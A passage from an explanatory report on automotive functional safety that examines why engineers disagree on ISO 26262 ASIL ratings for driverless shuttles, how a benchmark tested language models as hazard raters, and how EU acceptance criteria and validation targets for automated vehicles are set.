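| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart |
| 4 | Yes | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

The collision ratings in round 2 were three levels apart, although the paper's conclusion gives the largest difference as two levels. All three groups rated the collision's severity S3, so the difference came entirely from exposure (E) and controllability (C). Under the sum rule, an S3 event is ASIL C when the E and C class numbers add up to 6, and QM when they add up to 3 or less or when either is zero.

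In round 4, by contrast, all three groups rated the braking event ASIL A, but two chose severity S1 and the third chose S2. An S1 event is ASIL A only with exposure E4 and controllability C2, or with E3 and C3, and neither pair gives ASIL A for an S2 event. The third group must therefore also have disagreed with the others about exposure or controllability, and the differences offset each other in the final rating.

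Hidden differences like these can matter later. Suppose one group chose S2, E4 and C1, and another chose S1, E4 and C2, so both reached ASIL A. A driving study then finds that only 95% of people can avoid the harm, which corresponds to C2. The first group's event rises to ASIL B, while the second group's stays at A. An authority that had compared only the ASILs could not have foreseen this, so it needs to see all three ratings and the reasons for them.

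### How much the rules helped

Khastgir and colleagues conclude that their rules showed signs of making ratings more reliable, citing the agreement on the braking event in round 4 and a narrower spread of ratings for the collision. This conclusion is hard to defend given the rest of their data.

Rounds 2 and 3 are the best comparison because the groups had the same members and the main change was the addition of rules. For the collision, the largest gap between groups fell from three levels to two, but the two groups that had agreed no longer did. For the braking event, the largest gap grew from one level to two. The rules covered severity and controllability, yet controllability ratings varied more for both events after the rules were added. All the groups had rated the collision's severity S3 in round 2, but the severity rules led some of them to choose S2 in round 3.

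Participants agreed more closely in round 4, but every group had rules in the last two rounds, so the effect of the rules can't be separated from that of practice. By then every participant had discussed the same two events three times and could carry arguments from one table to another. Ratings of the braking event had moved closer together between rounds 1 and 2, before anyone had seen a rule.

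Chance could also explain the agreement, since there were only three groups. Two of the three had already chosen ASIL A for the braking event in round 2. If each group had an independent two-in-three chance of choosing A, all three would choose it about 30% of the time.

The researchers' expectation about exposure was also wrong. For the collision, exposure ratings varied more between groups than severity or controllability ratings did. Each group kept its exposure ratings from round 2 to round 3, so the disagreement between groups persisted. Khastgir and colleagues planned to add rules for exposure.

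Two of the three groups said the rules made the process more objective. The third disagreed because the parameters and the relationships between them were still open to interpretation. Participants wanted worked examples and more instruction. The researchers had also shortened the rules to fit the workshop, leaving out the type of collision, the slope of the road, and the city or country, so the engineers filled those gaps with their own assumptions.

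No replication appears to have been published. *WORKSHOP INVITATION*, an undated invitation from the conference organiser Automotive IQ, announces a fourth workshop, in Frankfurt, with revised rules, and mentions earlier workshops in North America and Sweden. The Frankfurt plan again had two rounds without rules followed by two with them, so it would have had the same problem with practice. *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) uses the severity rules for pedestrians to let a vehicle estimate the ASIL of its situation as it drives, but doesn't test whether engineers agree when they use the rules.

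A better test would randomly assign many groups to work with or without the rules, and give each group events it had not seen before. It would also need a separate check on whether the ratings were right.

### Consistent rules can be wrong

The controllability rules show why that separate check matters. Engineers look up how hard the pod can brake, how far away the obstacle is, how long remains before a collision, and how fast the pod is going. These are the ratings for a pod that can brake at 0.4 to 0.8 g, or roughly 4 to 8 m/s²:

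| Distance to obstacle | Time to collision | Below 11 km/h | 11 to 16 km/h | Above 16 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 m | Under 1 s | C2 | C1 | C3 |
| Under 6 m | 1 to 2 s | C1 | C1 | C2 |
| Under 6 m | Over 2 s | C1 | C0 | C2 |
| Over 6 m | Under 1 s | C2 | C1 | C2 |
| Over 6 m | 1 to 2 s | C0 | C0 | C2 |
| Over 6 m | Over 2 s | C1 | C0 | C1 |

In four of the six rows, a pod in the middle speed band gets an easier rating than a slower one. The rules for pods with weaker brakes do the same, also in four of six rows. This makes little physical sense, because the slower pod needs less braking for the same time to collision. To stop just short of a stationary obstacle, a pod with speed v and time to collision T must brake at v/(2T). With one second left, that is about 1.4 m/s² at 10 km/h and 2.1 m/s² at 15 km/h. It is also odd that, in the last two rows, having more time worsens the rating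 of a pod below 11 km/h from C0 to C1.

These errors can change the final result. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is less than 6 m away, with less than a second before impact. The severity rules give S1 if the pod is doing 10 km/h and S2 if it is doing 15 km/h. Exposure is E4 in both cases, so adding the severity, exposure and controllability ratings gives 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 for the slower pod and 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 for the faster one. Both are ASIL A, because the faster pod's oddly low controllability rating cancels out its higher severity rating. If Alder and Birch both followed these rules carefully, they would agree, but they would treat the faster pod no more strictly than the slower one.

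The severity rules also have weaknesses. If a pod travelling below 11 km/h hits a pedestrian who is standing still, the collision is rated S0, which means no injuries and leads straight to QM. But a frail person knocked over at 10 km/h could easily be hurt. Above 16 km/h, the rating is S2 for an almost stationary pedestrian and S3 for a walking one, so Alder and Birch will still give different ratings if they assume different pedestrians.

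Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not focus on validity. They planned to ask experts about it in later workshops and to keep revising the rules until ratings fully converged, but full convergence would not reveal errors like these.

### Why engineers disagree

Some disagreement arises because the standard leaves the borders between categories vague. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that E2 covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and E3 those that occur once a month or more. A situation that arises eight times a year could go in either class. The definition of E2 also refers to the great majority of drivers, while E3 refers to an average driver, and "great majority" could mean 51% or 99%.

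Engineers can also choose whether to rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time. Suppose Birch's shuttle passes a school entrance on every 20-minute trip, and passing it takes six seconds. The situation is E4 by frequency but E2 by duration in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, because it takes up 0.5% of operating time. The choice of method alone can change the ASIL by two levels.

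Rating by duration suits a fault that occurs at a random moment, such as a sudden loss of steering, while rating by frequency suits a fault that stays hidden until the situation arises, such as a backup brake that has already failed. Engineers who picture different faults will therefore choose different methods.

Under ISO 26262, engineers must choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt, as Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020) explain in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*. This rule helps a team that can't decide between two classes, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement when Alder's team is sure of S3 and Birch's team is equally sure of S2.

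Unstated assumptions are another cause. The workshop groups all heard the same briefing but started from different assumptions about the pod and the hazard. Experiments on industrial machinery, which the Finnish research centre VTT published in 2015, suggest how this happens. In one, 18 or 19 individuals and small groups used the risk tables in two machinery standards to rate each of nine short written cases. For one case, the ratings under ISO 13849 covered all six possible levels.

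In another case, a machine lost its steering. The standard the case came from gave it the highest level, apparently because such a machine may be driven in traffic. The description did not mention traffic, and only two of the 19 answers matched the standard. Across the nine cases, the number of matching answers rose with the readability of the description (correlation 0.90). In a second experiment with nine robot cases, the correlation was 0.69. VTT found no such relationship under the other standard, IEC 62061, and nine cases is a small sample. Still, a clearer description is an easy remedy that would help a vehicle team with any rating method.

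Ratings also depend on national context. One group in the pod workshop reported that engineers from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently, and asked for information about where the product would operate. Icy roads may be common in a Finnish winter but rare in southern Spain, so two different ratings of the same event could each be right for a different city. If Alder and Birch recorded the city with each rating, an assessor could tell this kind of difference from a real dispute.

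### Controllability without a driver

Controllability is particularly hard to rate for an ADS because engineers have traditionally rated it by what a human driver could do. Schildbach describes it as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a similar definition based on the driver's timely reactions, and argues that the controllability classes can't apply directly to vehicles that drive without an attentive driver because they assume one.

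Putze and colleagues quote ISO 26262's definition of controllability differently, as relying on the timely reactions of "the persons involved", possibly with outside support. That wording would support Birch's C2 rating, which relied on pedestrians' reactions. Stolte and colleagues similarly rated the controllability of their roadworks vehicle by what the surrounding traffic could do. They expected controllability to be very low for highly automated vehicles with passengers. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also caution that other road users can often do little.

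A company could reasonably conclude from this that a driverless shuttle should always get C3, which would give Alder and Birch one fewer rating to argue about. But a fixed C3 would not reflect that some shuttles move slowly enough for people to step aside, which may make them safer.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes two replacements for the driver's reactions. "Transferability" is the system's ability to fall back to a safe state by itself. "Predictability" is how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do. Predictability fits the existing definition fairly well, because a pedestrian who can tell that a shuttle isn't stopping is more likely to get out of the way.

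Transferability is harder to include in a controllability rating. Schranner and colleagues note that engineers carry out the HARA as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms. The ASIL then determines how rigorously they must build those mechanisms. If Birch counted its own fallback system when rating controllability, the fallback would lower the ASIL that determines how rigorously the fallback itself must be built. The workshop's controllability rules have a similar problem because they rely on the pod's emergency braking, and its normal braking ability is irrelevant if it hits someone because its brakes have failed.

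### The cost of a higher rating

A lower rating can greatly reduce development effort and cost. Krisper states that moving a borderline case from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort. As a rough comparison, 61 respondents to a VTT survey, mostly from the machinery sector, estimated that raising an existing control system from safety level SIL 1 to SIL 2 would cost about 80% more on average. Their estimates ranged from under 20% to 200%.

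Neither source measured whether cost changes ratings. The engineers in the pod workshop and the machinery experiments disagreed even though they had no product budget at stake, and those in the machinery experiments tended to rate risks slightly higher than the reference answers. Engineers can therefore disagree without cost pressure, but cost could still push ratings down in real projects. A researcher could test this by asking groups to rate the same event and telling only some of them what each ASIL would cost.

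### SAE J2980 and other guidance

SAE J2980 is the best-known attempt to narrow these differences for vehicles. It is a voluntary recommended practice that gives a method for choosing an ASIL, with example results. The first edition, SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2015), covered collision hazards in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. Khastgir and colleagues found that it had one table for severity, based on speed and type of collision, but no guidance for rating exposure or controllability. They also thought the severity table left out too many factors.

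Engineers can at least base a severity table of this kind on crash data. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a method that uses delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash. Engineers work out the delta-V for a given type of collision and use crash statistics to find the likely range of injuries. Suppose a two-tonne shuttle travelling at 25 km/h hits a stationary one-tonne car, and the two move on together at about 17 km/h. The shuttle's speed changes by 8 km/h and the car's by 17 km/h, so the people in the car are likely to have worse injuries. Two teams that use the same crash statistics and assume the same collision should reach similar severity ratings.

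The current edition (SAE International, 2023) still covers only collision hazards from systems that control the vehicle's motion. The committee prioritized these systems because their hazards generally have higher ASILs. The guidance therefore applies to a shuttle steering into a cyclist, but not to its doors closing on a passenger.

The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that published example ratings, such as those from the German industry association, are also not binding, because manufacturers cannot delegate their duty to assess their own circumstances. An authority could still ask a company why it departed from a published example, which would reveal the reasons for a disagreement.

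### Adding up categories

Even if everyone agreed on the three classes, the ASIL might be a poor measure of risk. S, E and C are ordinal scales, so they rank the classes without measuring the distance between them. Krisper objects that adding ordinal numbers has no mathematical basis, because the numbers are only labels.

The objection is weaker for exposure and controllability, because their classes are roughly logarithmic. Both scales have limits at 1% and 10%, measured as the share of operating time for exposure and the share of people who fail to avoid the harm for controllability. Severity classes have no such numerical limits. In the ASIL table, a step from S2 to S3 has the same effect as a tenfold rise in exposure, which implies that a probably fatal injury is about ten times as bad as a severe one that the victim will probably survive. Companies make that value judgement whenever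 they use the table, usually without discussing it.

The boundaries between classes cause further problems. The invented events below all have severity S3. If the situation and the failure to avoid harm are independent, multiplying their shares gives a rough measure of relative risk.

| Event | Share of operating time | Share of people who can't avoid the harm | Product | Ratings | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
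| Steering fault near cyclists | 9% | 9% | 0.8% | S3, E3, C2 | B |
| Steering fault near parked cars | 11% | 11% | 1.2% | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Brake fault on a hill | 9% | 90% | 8.1% | S3, E3, C3 | C |

The second event is only about one and a half times as risky as the first, but its ASIL is two levels higher. The third is nearly seven times as risky as the second but has a lower ASIL. Krisper calls this kind of reversal "risk inversion". A small difference between two companies' data can therefore lead to very different development requirements.

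In VTT's experiments, the same people rated the same cases under both machinery standards. After the researchers converted the results to a common scale, 42% of the answers under ISO 13849 fell at the second-lowest of four levels, compared with 13% under IEC 62061. The results differed partly because few cells in the IEC 62061 table lead to that level. Some of the disagreement between companies may likewise come from the table rather than the engineers.

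Krisper recommends replacing the classes with numerical ranges and probability distributions, which would remove the sudden jumps at class borders, preserve small differences, and show how uncertain the engineers are. Alder and Birch would still need data on situations that no driverless shuttle has yet met, and they could choose different ranges. Krisper accepts that numerical methods can also leave out important factors. The main advantage of numerical methods for comparing companies is that a disagreement between 9% and 11% would appear as a small difference.

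### Training and checking the raters

Companies can also try to make the engineers themselves more consistent. They can calibrate raters by training them on shared examples until their ratings match. They can have a second team repeat the analysis and look for bias in the first team's assumptions. Khastgir and colleagues consider a second team impractical in the car industry because of the time and staff needed. They also cite a study of a system for classifying accident causes, in which training improved agreement, but ratings still varied significantly between raters and when the same person rated again.

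*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing how well AI language models can carry out a HARA, reports much higher agreement. Its 3,000 cases come from industrial projects, and all involve a vehicle that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Certified functional safety engineers had originally rated the cases in workshops. For the benchmark, reviewers trained on the rating definitions and on difficult examples, and then two of them checked each case independently. They agreed on about 90% of the items, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

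This figure is not comparable with the workshop results, because the reviewers were checking existing ratings, and accepting a colleague's C2 is easier than arriving at C2 alone. If two reviewers each independently objected to a random 5% of the ratings, they would still agree about 90% of the time. The figure also covers written descriptions, and Wu and colleagues do not report agreement on severity, exposure and controllability separately. Training may well have helped, but the study had no untrained reviewers for comparison.

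### Language models as raters

Language models could make ratings more consistent if companies gave them the same cases and instructions. So far, researchers have mostly studied whether the models save time or match existing expert ratings. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024) had two groups of four engineers analyze the same emergency braking system. The group that used a language model took 20 hours, compared with 100 for the other group, and identified more of the hazards by the researchers' measure. The paper does not report whether the two groups' ratings agreed.

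In *SAFARI*, Wu and colleagues directly tested the ratings of nine models: GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, and two sizes of Qwen3.5 (122B-A10B and 397B-A17B). Each model received three solved examples and then rated cases from a test set of 1,000. In a second version, the researchers also asked each model to write out its reasoning before answering.

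Their main measure is macro-F1. The F1 score for each ASIL is the harmonic mean of two shares, which are the fraction of cases the model placed at that level that belong there and the fraction of cases belonging there that the model found. It is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores across the levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. If 60% of cases are QM and a model labels every case QM, it is right 60% of the time. However, it scores 0.75 for QM and zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is about 0.19.

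GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for ASIL, at 0.261, and matched the expert ASIL in 41.5% of cases. A set of simple fixed rules, such as giving S3 to every case with a pedestrian or cyclist, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models did best on severity, where the top score was 0.514, and worst on controllability, where it was 0.216.

An error in rating controllability can change the final ASIL. In one case, a car slowing down from 40 km/h at a junction produces unwanted drive force while a pedestrian is crossing 33 m ahead. The experts rated this S3, E4 and C1, which is ASIL B. A model's ratings matched theirs for severity and exposure, but its controllability rating was C3, which raised the result to ASIL D. The experts' rating is plausible because a driver who took a full second to react would need to brake at about 2.8 m/s² to stop in time. That is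 well within a normal car's ability, although the unwanted drive force would make it somewhat harder.

Asking the models to reason step by step often made their ratings worse, with more cases dangerously underrated. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated QM, which would exempt those cases from special safety requirements, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the benchmark, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

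The low scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark has no score for engineers who rate the same cases from scratch. The pod workshop suggests that engineers' ratings might also differ considerably from the recorded ones. The cases cover only one type of malfunction, so the results may not carry over to problems such as late detection of a cyclist. Newer models have come out since the test, and the best of them may do much better, but no *SAFARI* results for them appear to be public as of early December 2026.

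Alder and Birch could still get different ratings if they used the same model, because the wording of the prompt made a large difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5.5's share of correct ASILs from 41.5% to 21.4% but raised Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's from 23.7% to 53.3%. The companies would need to agree on the model, the prompt and the solved examples, then check the answers against evidence from real vehicles.

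## How safe is safe enough

Even if Alder and Birch rated every hazard the same, each would still have to decide whether the risk left in the finished shuttle is low enough. According to Koopman and Widen, engineers following ISO 26262 in practice reduce the risk of each hazard separately and call the system safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks of unrelated hazards, so a shuttle with 200 hazards, each just below the limit, could pass as easily as one with 20. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks, but the company still needs to know what to compare the total with.

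### "Safety" and "unreasonable risk"

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and ISO 21448 adopts that definition. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition does not specify whose moral concepts count or how an engineer could identify them.

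*Risk Management Core* (2023), a formal vocabulary for risk in automated driving, treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms. It uses the acceptance criterion to define the absence of unreasonable risk, so whoever sets the criterion also decides what "safe" means.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found no definition of "safety" or "risk" in UN Regulation 157, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the German road traffic act and its implementing ordinance, or the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The paper then inferred from each text's wording whether it implies an absolute notion of safety, which allows no risk, or a relative one, which allows some.

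| Text | Implied notion of safety | Implied target |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Relative | No more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Relative | No more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations |
| German ordinance | Absolute in some places, relative in others | No danger to people, no more danger than local traffic usually poses, or safer than human-driven vehicles |
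| UK Act | Relative | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |

The German ordinance is the least consistent. One paragraph forbids driverless vehicles from endangering life and limb, and another requires the authority to revoke a permit if it cannot rule out such dangers. Taken literally, these rules would ban the vehicles, because no vehicle on an open road is free of risk. A third paragraph accepts the level of danger typical of local traffic, while an annex calls for test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. If Alder's shuttle exactly matched the local accident record, it would satisfy the third paragraph but not the annex. Nolte and colleagues warn that courts may have to settle such questions.

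They also quote a single definition of unreasonable risk for the UN and EU texts, but the two define it differently. The UN regulation uses a competently and carefully driven vehicle as the comparison. The European Commission's definition mentions only a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. The careful driver appears later in the EU text, among the data a manufacturer should take into account. A company that relied on the EU definition alone could compare its shuttle with all drivers, including drunk ones.

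Nolte and colleagues, whose review predates UN Regulation 185, make three recommendations to regulators. The first is to remove the contradictions and clarify words such as "safety" and "risk". The second is to consider how a broader notion of risk could make developers take account of effects such as inconvenience to the public. The third is to choose wording that encourages developers to record the reasons for their trade-offs, for example between safety and mobility. The third recommendation would most help an authority compare companies, because two companies can set the same target for different reasons.

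### Harm beyond injuries

Koopman and Widen want to redefine safety because they think existing definitions miss problems that robotaxis have already caused. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. In some such cases, a vehicle stops because its software cannot handle a situation safely, which lowers the risk of a crash but can delay a fire engine. Nobody has definitively linked the reported incidents to an injury, so a company that counts only direct physical harm from its vehicle could leave them out of its analysis.

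Like Warg and colleagues, they worry that a low total can hide who bears the risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die now, including 40 pedestrians. This result would seem to satisfy the EU definition, which refers to the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users. Because of this concern, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, adds regulatory, legal and ethical considerations to the technical ones.

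Under one proposal, a system is acceptably safe if it meets all of its safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or other aspects of the system. One constraint could require a lower total risk than human drivers, and another could limit pedestrian deaths. The proposal would also redefine risk to include patterns of losses and how important the consequences are to stakeholders.

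Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk can cover these concerns. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives can include keeping roads clear for ambulances. Engineers can also keep the usual definition of risk and extend "harm" to violations of things people value, such as mobility or compliance with the law. They think the new term "loss" mostly moves the complexity from one word to another.

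Koopman and Widen anticipated a similar objection. They argue that companies that mainly want to comply have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and that standards should be explicit. Theirs is the stronger argument for consistency between companies. If a definition only permits a broad reading, Alder may count blocked fire engines while Birch does not, and both will comply. Nolte and colleagues partly concede the point by asking regulators for more explicit wording.

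However, the wider definition could create new disagreements. Alder might consult the fire service and disability groups about its constraints, while Birch consults only its passengers. Specific rules would be easier to compare. Koopman and Widen give the example of requiring a vehicle to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren and lights on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates.

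### Paragraph 7.1.1 and its footnote

Paragraph 7.1.1 of Annex II to EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives the paragraph's only number, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and the footnote says it "could be considered" when a system first enters the market. The manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that they lead to no unreasonable risk compared with similar services. The European Commission's 2026 amendment did not change the paragraph or the footnote.

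*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding document from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains how manufacturers and authorities may read the paragraph. It confirms that the footnote is only an example and that a criterion can be quantitative or qualitative. Possible metrics include deaths per hour, per kilometre or per trip, injury rates, collision rates and the energy of impact. A manufacturer that has no data on a truly comparable human-driven service doesn't have to use data on a less comparable one. It can instead propose another approach to the authority, such as expert judgement.

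Alder could therefore promise fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, while Birch promises fewer than one collision in a million trips. Both could be acceptable under paragraph 7.1.1, but an authority could not tell which is stricter without knowing how long the trips last and what share of collisions are fatal.

Much of the guidance supports stricter targets. Ciuffo and colleagues note that general accident data mix careful drivers with everyone else and do not show which accidents modern safety technology could have prevented. A manufacturer could set a more ambitious target to compensate. It may also consider the public's low tolerance for crashes involving automated vehicles, and according to the guidance, tightening the criteria over time may be good practice. But these steps are all voluntary, so a cautious company and a less cautious one can both follow the guidance and set different targets.

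The hourly unit also has a different effect at different speeds. Dividing 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour by the average speed gives the limit per kilometre:

- At 20 km/h, the limit is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre, or one death in 200 million kilometres.
- At 100 km/h, it is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre, or one in a billion kilometres.

The same hourly limit therefore allows a slow shuttle to cause five times as many deaths per kilometre as a motorway vehicle. Over a 10-kilometre trip, it allows a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the shuttle and 10⁻⁸ for the motorway vehicle.

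### How the comparable service moves the target

Ciuffo and colleagues give four examples of comparable services: buses for automated shuttles, taxis for robotaxis, trucks for hub-to-hub vehicles, and ordinary parking for automated valet parking. Because these are only examples, the manufacturer still has to choose a comparable service, and the right choice is not always obvious. An eight-seat shuttle that drives around a campus on request resembles both a bus and a taxi.

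French accident data show how much this choice matters. DGITM's *Safety validation of automated road transport systems* (2022), a French transport ministry report that contributed to preparing the EU regulation, calculated deaths per kilometre for several kinds of traffic. The last column of the table below converts these to hourly rates for a vehicle averaging 20 km/h.

| French reference traffic | Deaths per km | Deaths per hour at 20 km/h |
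|---|---|---|
| Motorways, all vehicles, 2012–2018 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| National roads, all vehicles, 2012–2018 | 5.71 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Urban buses and coaches outside the Paris region, 2012–2019 | 3.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

If Alder uses the footnote's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and Birch uses the French bus record, Birch's target allows about eight times as many deaths. At 100 km/h, the footnote's figure is only about 13% stricter than the French motorway record. To meet the footnote's figure, a city shuttle would therefore have to be much safer than the French record for buses, while a motorway vehicle would have to be only slightly safer than the motorway record.

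The bus figure depends on the cities included. For a group of 21 main cities, six other urban areas and the Paris region, DGITM calculated an average of 2.92 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per kilometre, about a quarter lower. The gap between buses and national roads also depends on whether a company compares deaths or injuries. The bus death rate is about seven times the rate on national roads, while the bus injury rate is about 22 times as high.

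DGITM did not publish hourly rates because the conversion requires strong assumptions about speed. If buses averaged 15 km/h instead of 20, their hourly death rate would fall from 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ with the same accident record. The data also cannot be used to determine what caused a crash, so they include deaths that neither the bus nor its driver could have prevented.

Vehicle size also affects the comparison, because the rates are per kilometre driven, regardless of how many people a vehicle carries. A full city bus may carry 40 passengers, while a small shuttle carries eight. If five shuttles replaced one bus and each had the same risk per kilometre as the bus, there would be five times as many deaths for the same passenger transport. Birch could therefore match the buses' rate per kilometre and still make the city's transport more dangerous.

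### Four rules for setting a target

Other industries have general rules for deciding how much risk to accept. ISO 21448 lists four of them as possible reasons for accepting a risk. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) explains how three of them lead to numerical safety requirements.

GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no riskier than an equivalent existing one. The result depends on which existing system the company chooses, as the French data show. Sources also differ on whether equal risk is enough. Junietz and colleagues allow it, but *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes GAMAB as requiring the new system to be safer than existing ones.

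Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) bases its limit on the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten. The railway safety standard EN 50126 allows any one technical system to add no more than a twentieth of that rate, because people are exposed to several systems at once. With the mortality data Junietz and colleagues used, the limit is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year. The limit does not depend on how dangerous today's buses or drivers are.

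Under the ALARP rule, the company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Junietz and colleagues cite one set of limits that treats a yearly risk of death above about 10⁻⁴, roughly the risk from road traffic, as unacceptable. Under these limits, companies aren't expected to reduce a risk that is already below about 10⁻⁷, roughly the chance of a lightning strike. Between the two, the company weighs the cost of each safety measure against its benefit. Alder might fit an extra sensor that Birch rejects as too expensive, and both could have followed the rule.

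The fourth rule, a positive risk balance, requires automated driving to cause less harm than human driving, but does not specify how much less. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this principle in 2017.

The rules use different units, so to compare them the company needs to know how much people use the service. If a regular passenger spends 250 hours a year in Alder's shuttle, dividing the yearly limits by 250 gives the hourly limits for that person.

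| Rule | Starting figure | Hourly target | Whose deaths count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB, French bus record | 3.96 × 10⁻⁸ per km | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ at 20 km/h | Everyone killed in accidents involving the vehicle |
| MEM | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year | 10⁻⁸ | One regular passenger |
| ALARP, upper limit | 10⁻⁴ per year | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | One regular passenger |
| ALARP, lower limit | 10⁻⁷ per year | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One regular passenger |
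| Positive risk balance, French bus record | 3.96 × 10⁻⁸ per km | Anything below 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Everyone killed in accidents involving the vehicle |

The GAMAB target is 79 times the MEM target, partly because they cover different people. With eight regular passengers on board, the MEM limit allows 8 × 10⁻⁸ expected passenger deaths per vehicle hour, only about a tenth of the bus record. MEM would allow five times the hourly risk for a passenger who used the shuttle for 50 hours a year. An authority that receives two targets therefore needs to know which rule each company applied, who is at risk and for how long.

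Pedestrians do not choose to take on the risk from autonomous vehicles. Junietz and colleagues report that people accept a yearly risk of death of about 10⁻⁵ at work, about 10⁻⁶ for involuntary risks such as a train crash, and about 10⁻⁷ for risks from major technologies such as nuclear power. A company could therefore reasonably set a stricter limit for pedestrians than for passengers, who benefit from the ride. A single total for all deaths would not show whether it had done so.

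The public may still reject a target derived from one of these rules. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people demanded substantially greater safety from automated vehicles than from human drivers. If "societal moral concepts" means what the public would accept, matching the bus record may not be enough. But the public may overestimate how safe human driving is. The same paper cites research by Nees in which most people rated themselves as above-average drivers.

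### Showing that the system meets the target

An acceptance criterion sets a limit on the risk on the road. A company then needs a validation target, a test result that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448 derives the validation target from the acceptance criterion.

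Suppose fatal crashes occur independently and at a constant rate A per hour. The chance of seeing none in τ hours is e^(−Aτ). The company wants this chance to be at most α if the system is only just at the limit, so that a worse system would rarely pass by luck. The shortest test is therefore

τ = −ln(α) / A.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0. With A = 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the company needs about 30 million hours of driving without a death. That is 600 million kilometres at 20 km/h, or 3 billion at 100 km/h. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, the yearly limit for one type under the EU's small-series scheme, would take more than four and a half years to drive those hours at 12 hours a day. If Birch used the French bus record as its target instead, it would need only about 3.8 million hours.

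Good systems can also fail this test. A shuttle with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A company could plan from the start to allow one death, but the test would then need about 47 million hours. The company cannot simply extend a failed test, because extra chances would make an unsafe system more likely to pass.

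Junietz and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove any of these risk levels before launch. They draw a comparison with aviation, where each new generation of aircraft at first had a higher fatal accident rate than the existing fleet, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. They recommend close monitoring after launch and warn that an overly strict approval process could delay a technology that would save lives. The comparison supports monitoring more than early launch, because the aircraft had a supervising crew, which a driverless shuttle lacks.

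Companies therefore turn to indirect evidence, which needs less driving but more assumptions. One method in ISO 21448 replaces a rare injury with a more common event that could cause it. The permitted rate of the common event is

R = A / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃),

where p₁ is the share of these events in which someone is exposed to danger, p₂ is the share of those cases that nobody can control, and p₃ is the share of uncontrolled cases that lead to the injury in question.

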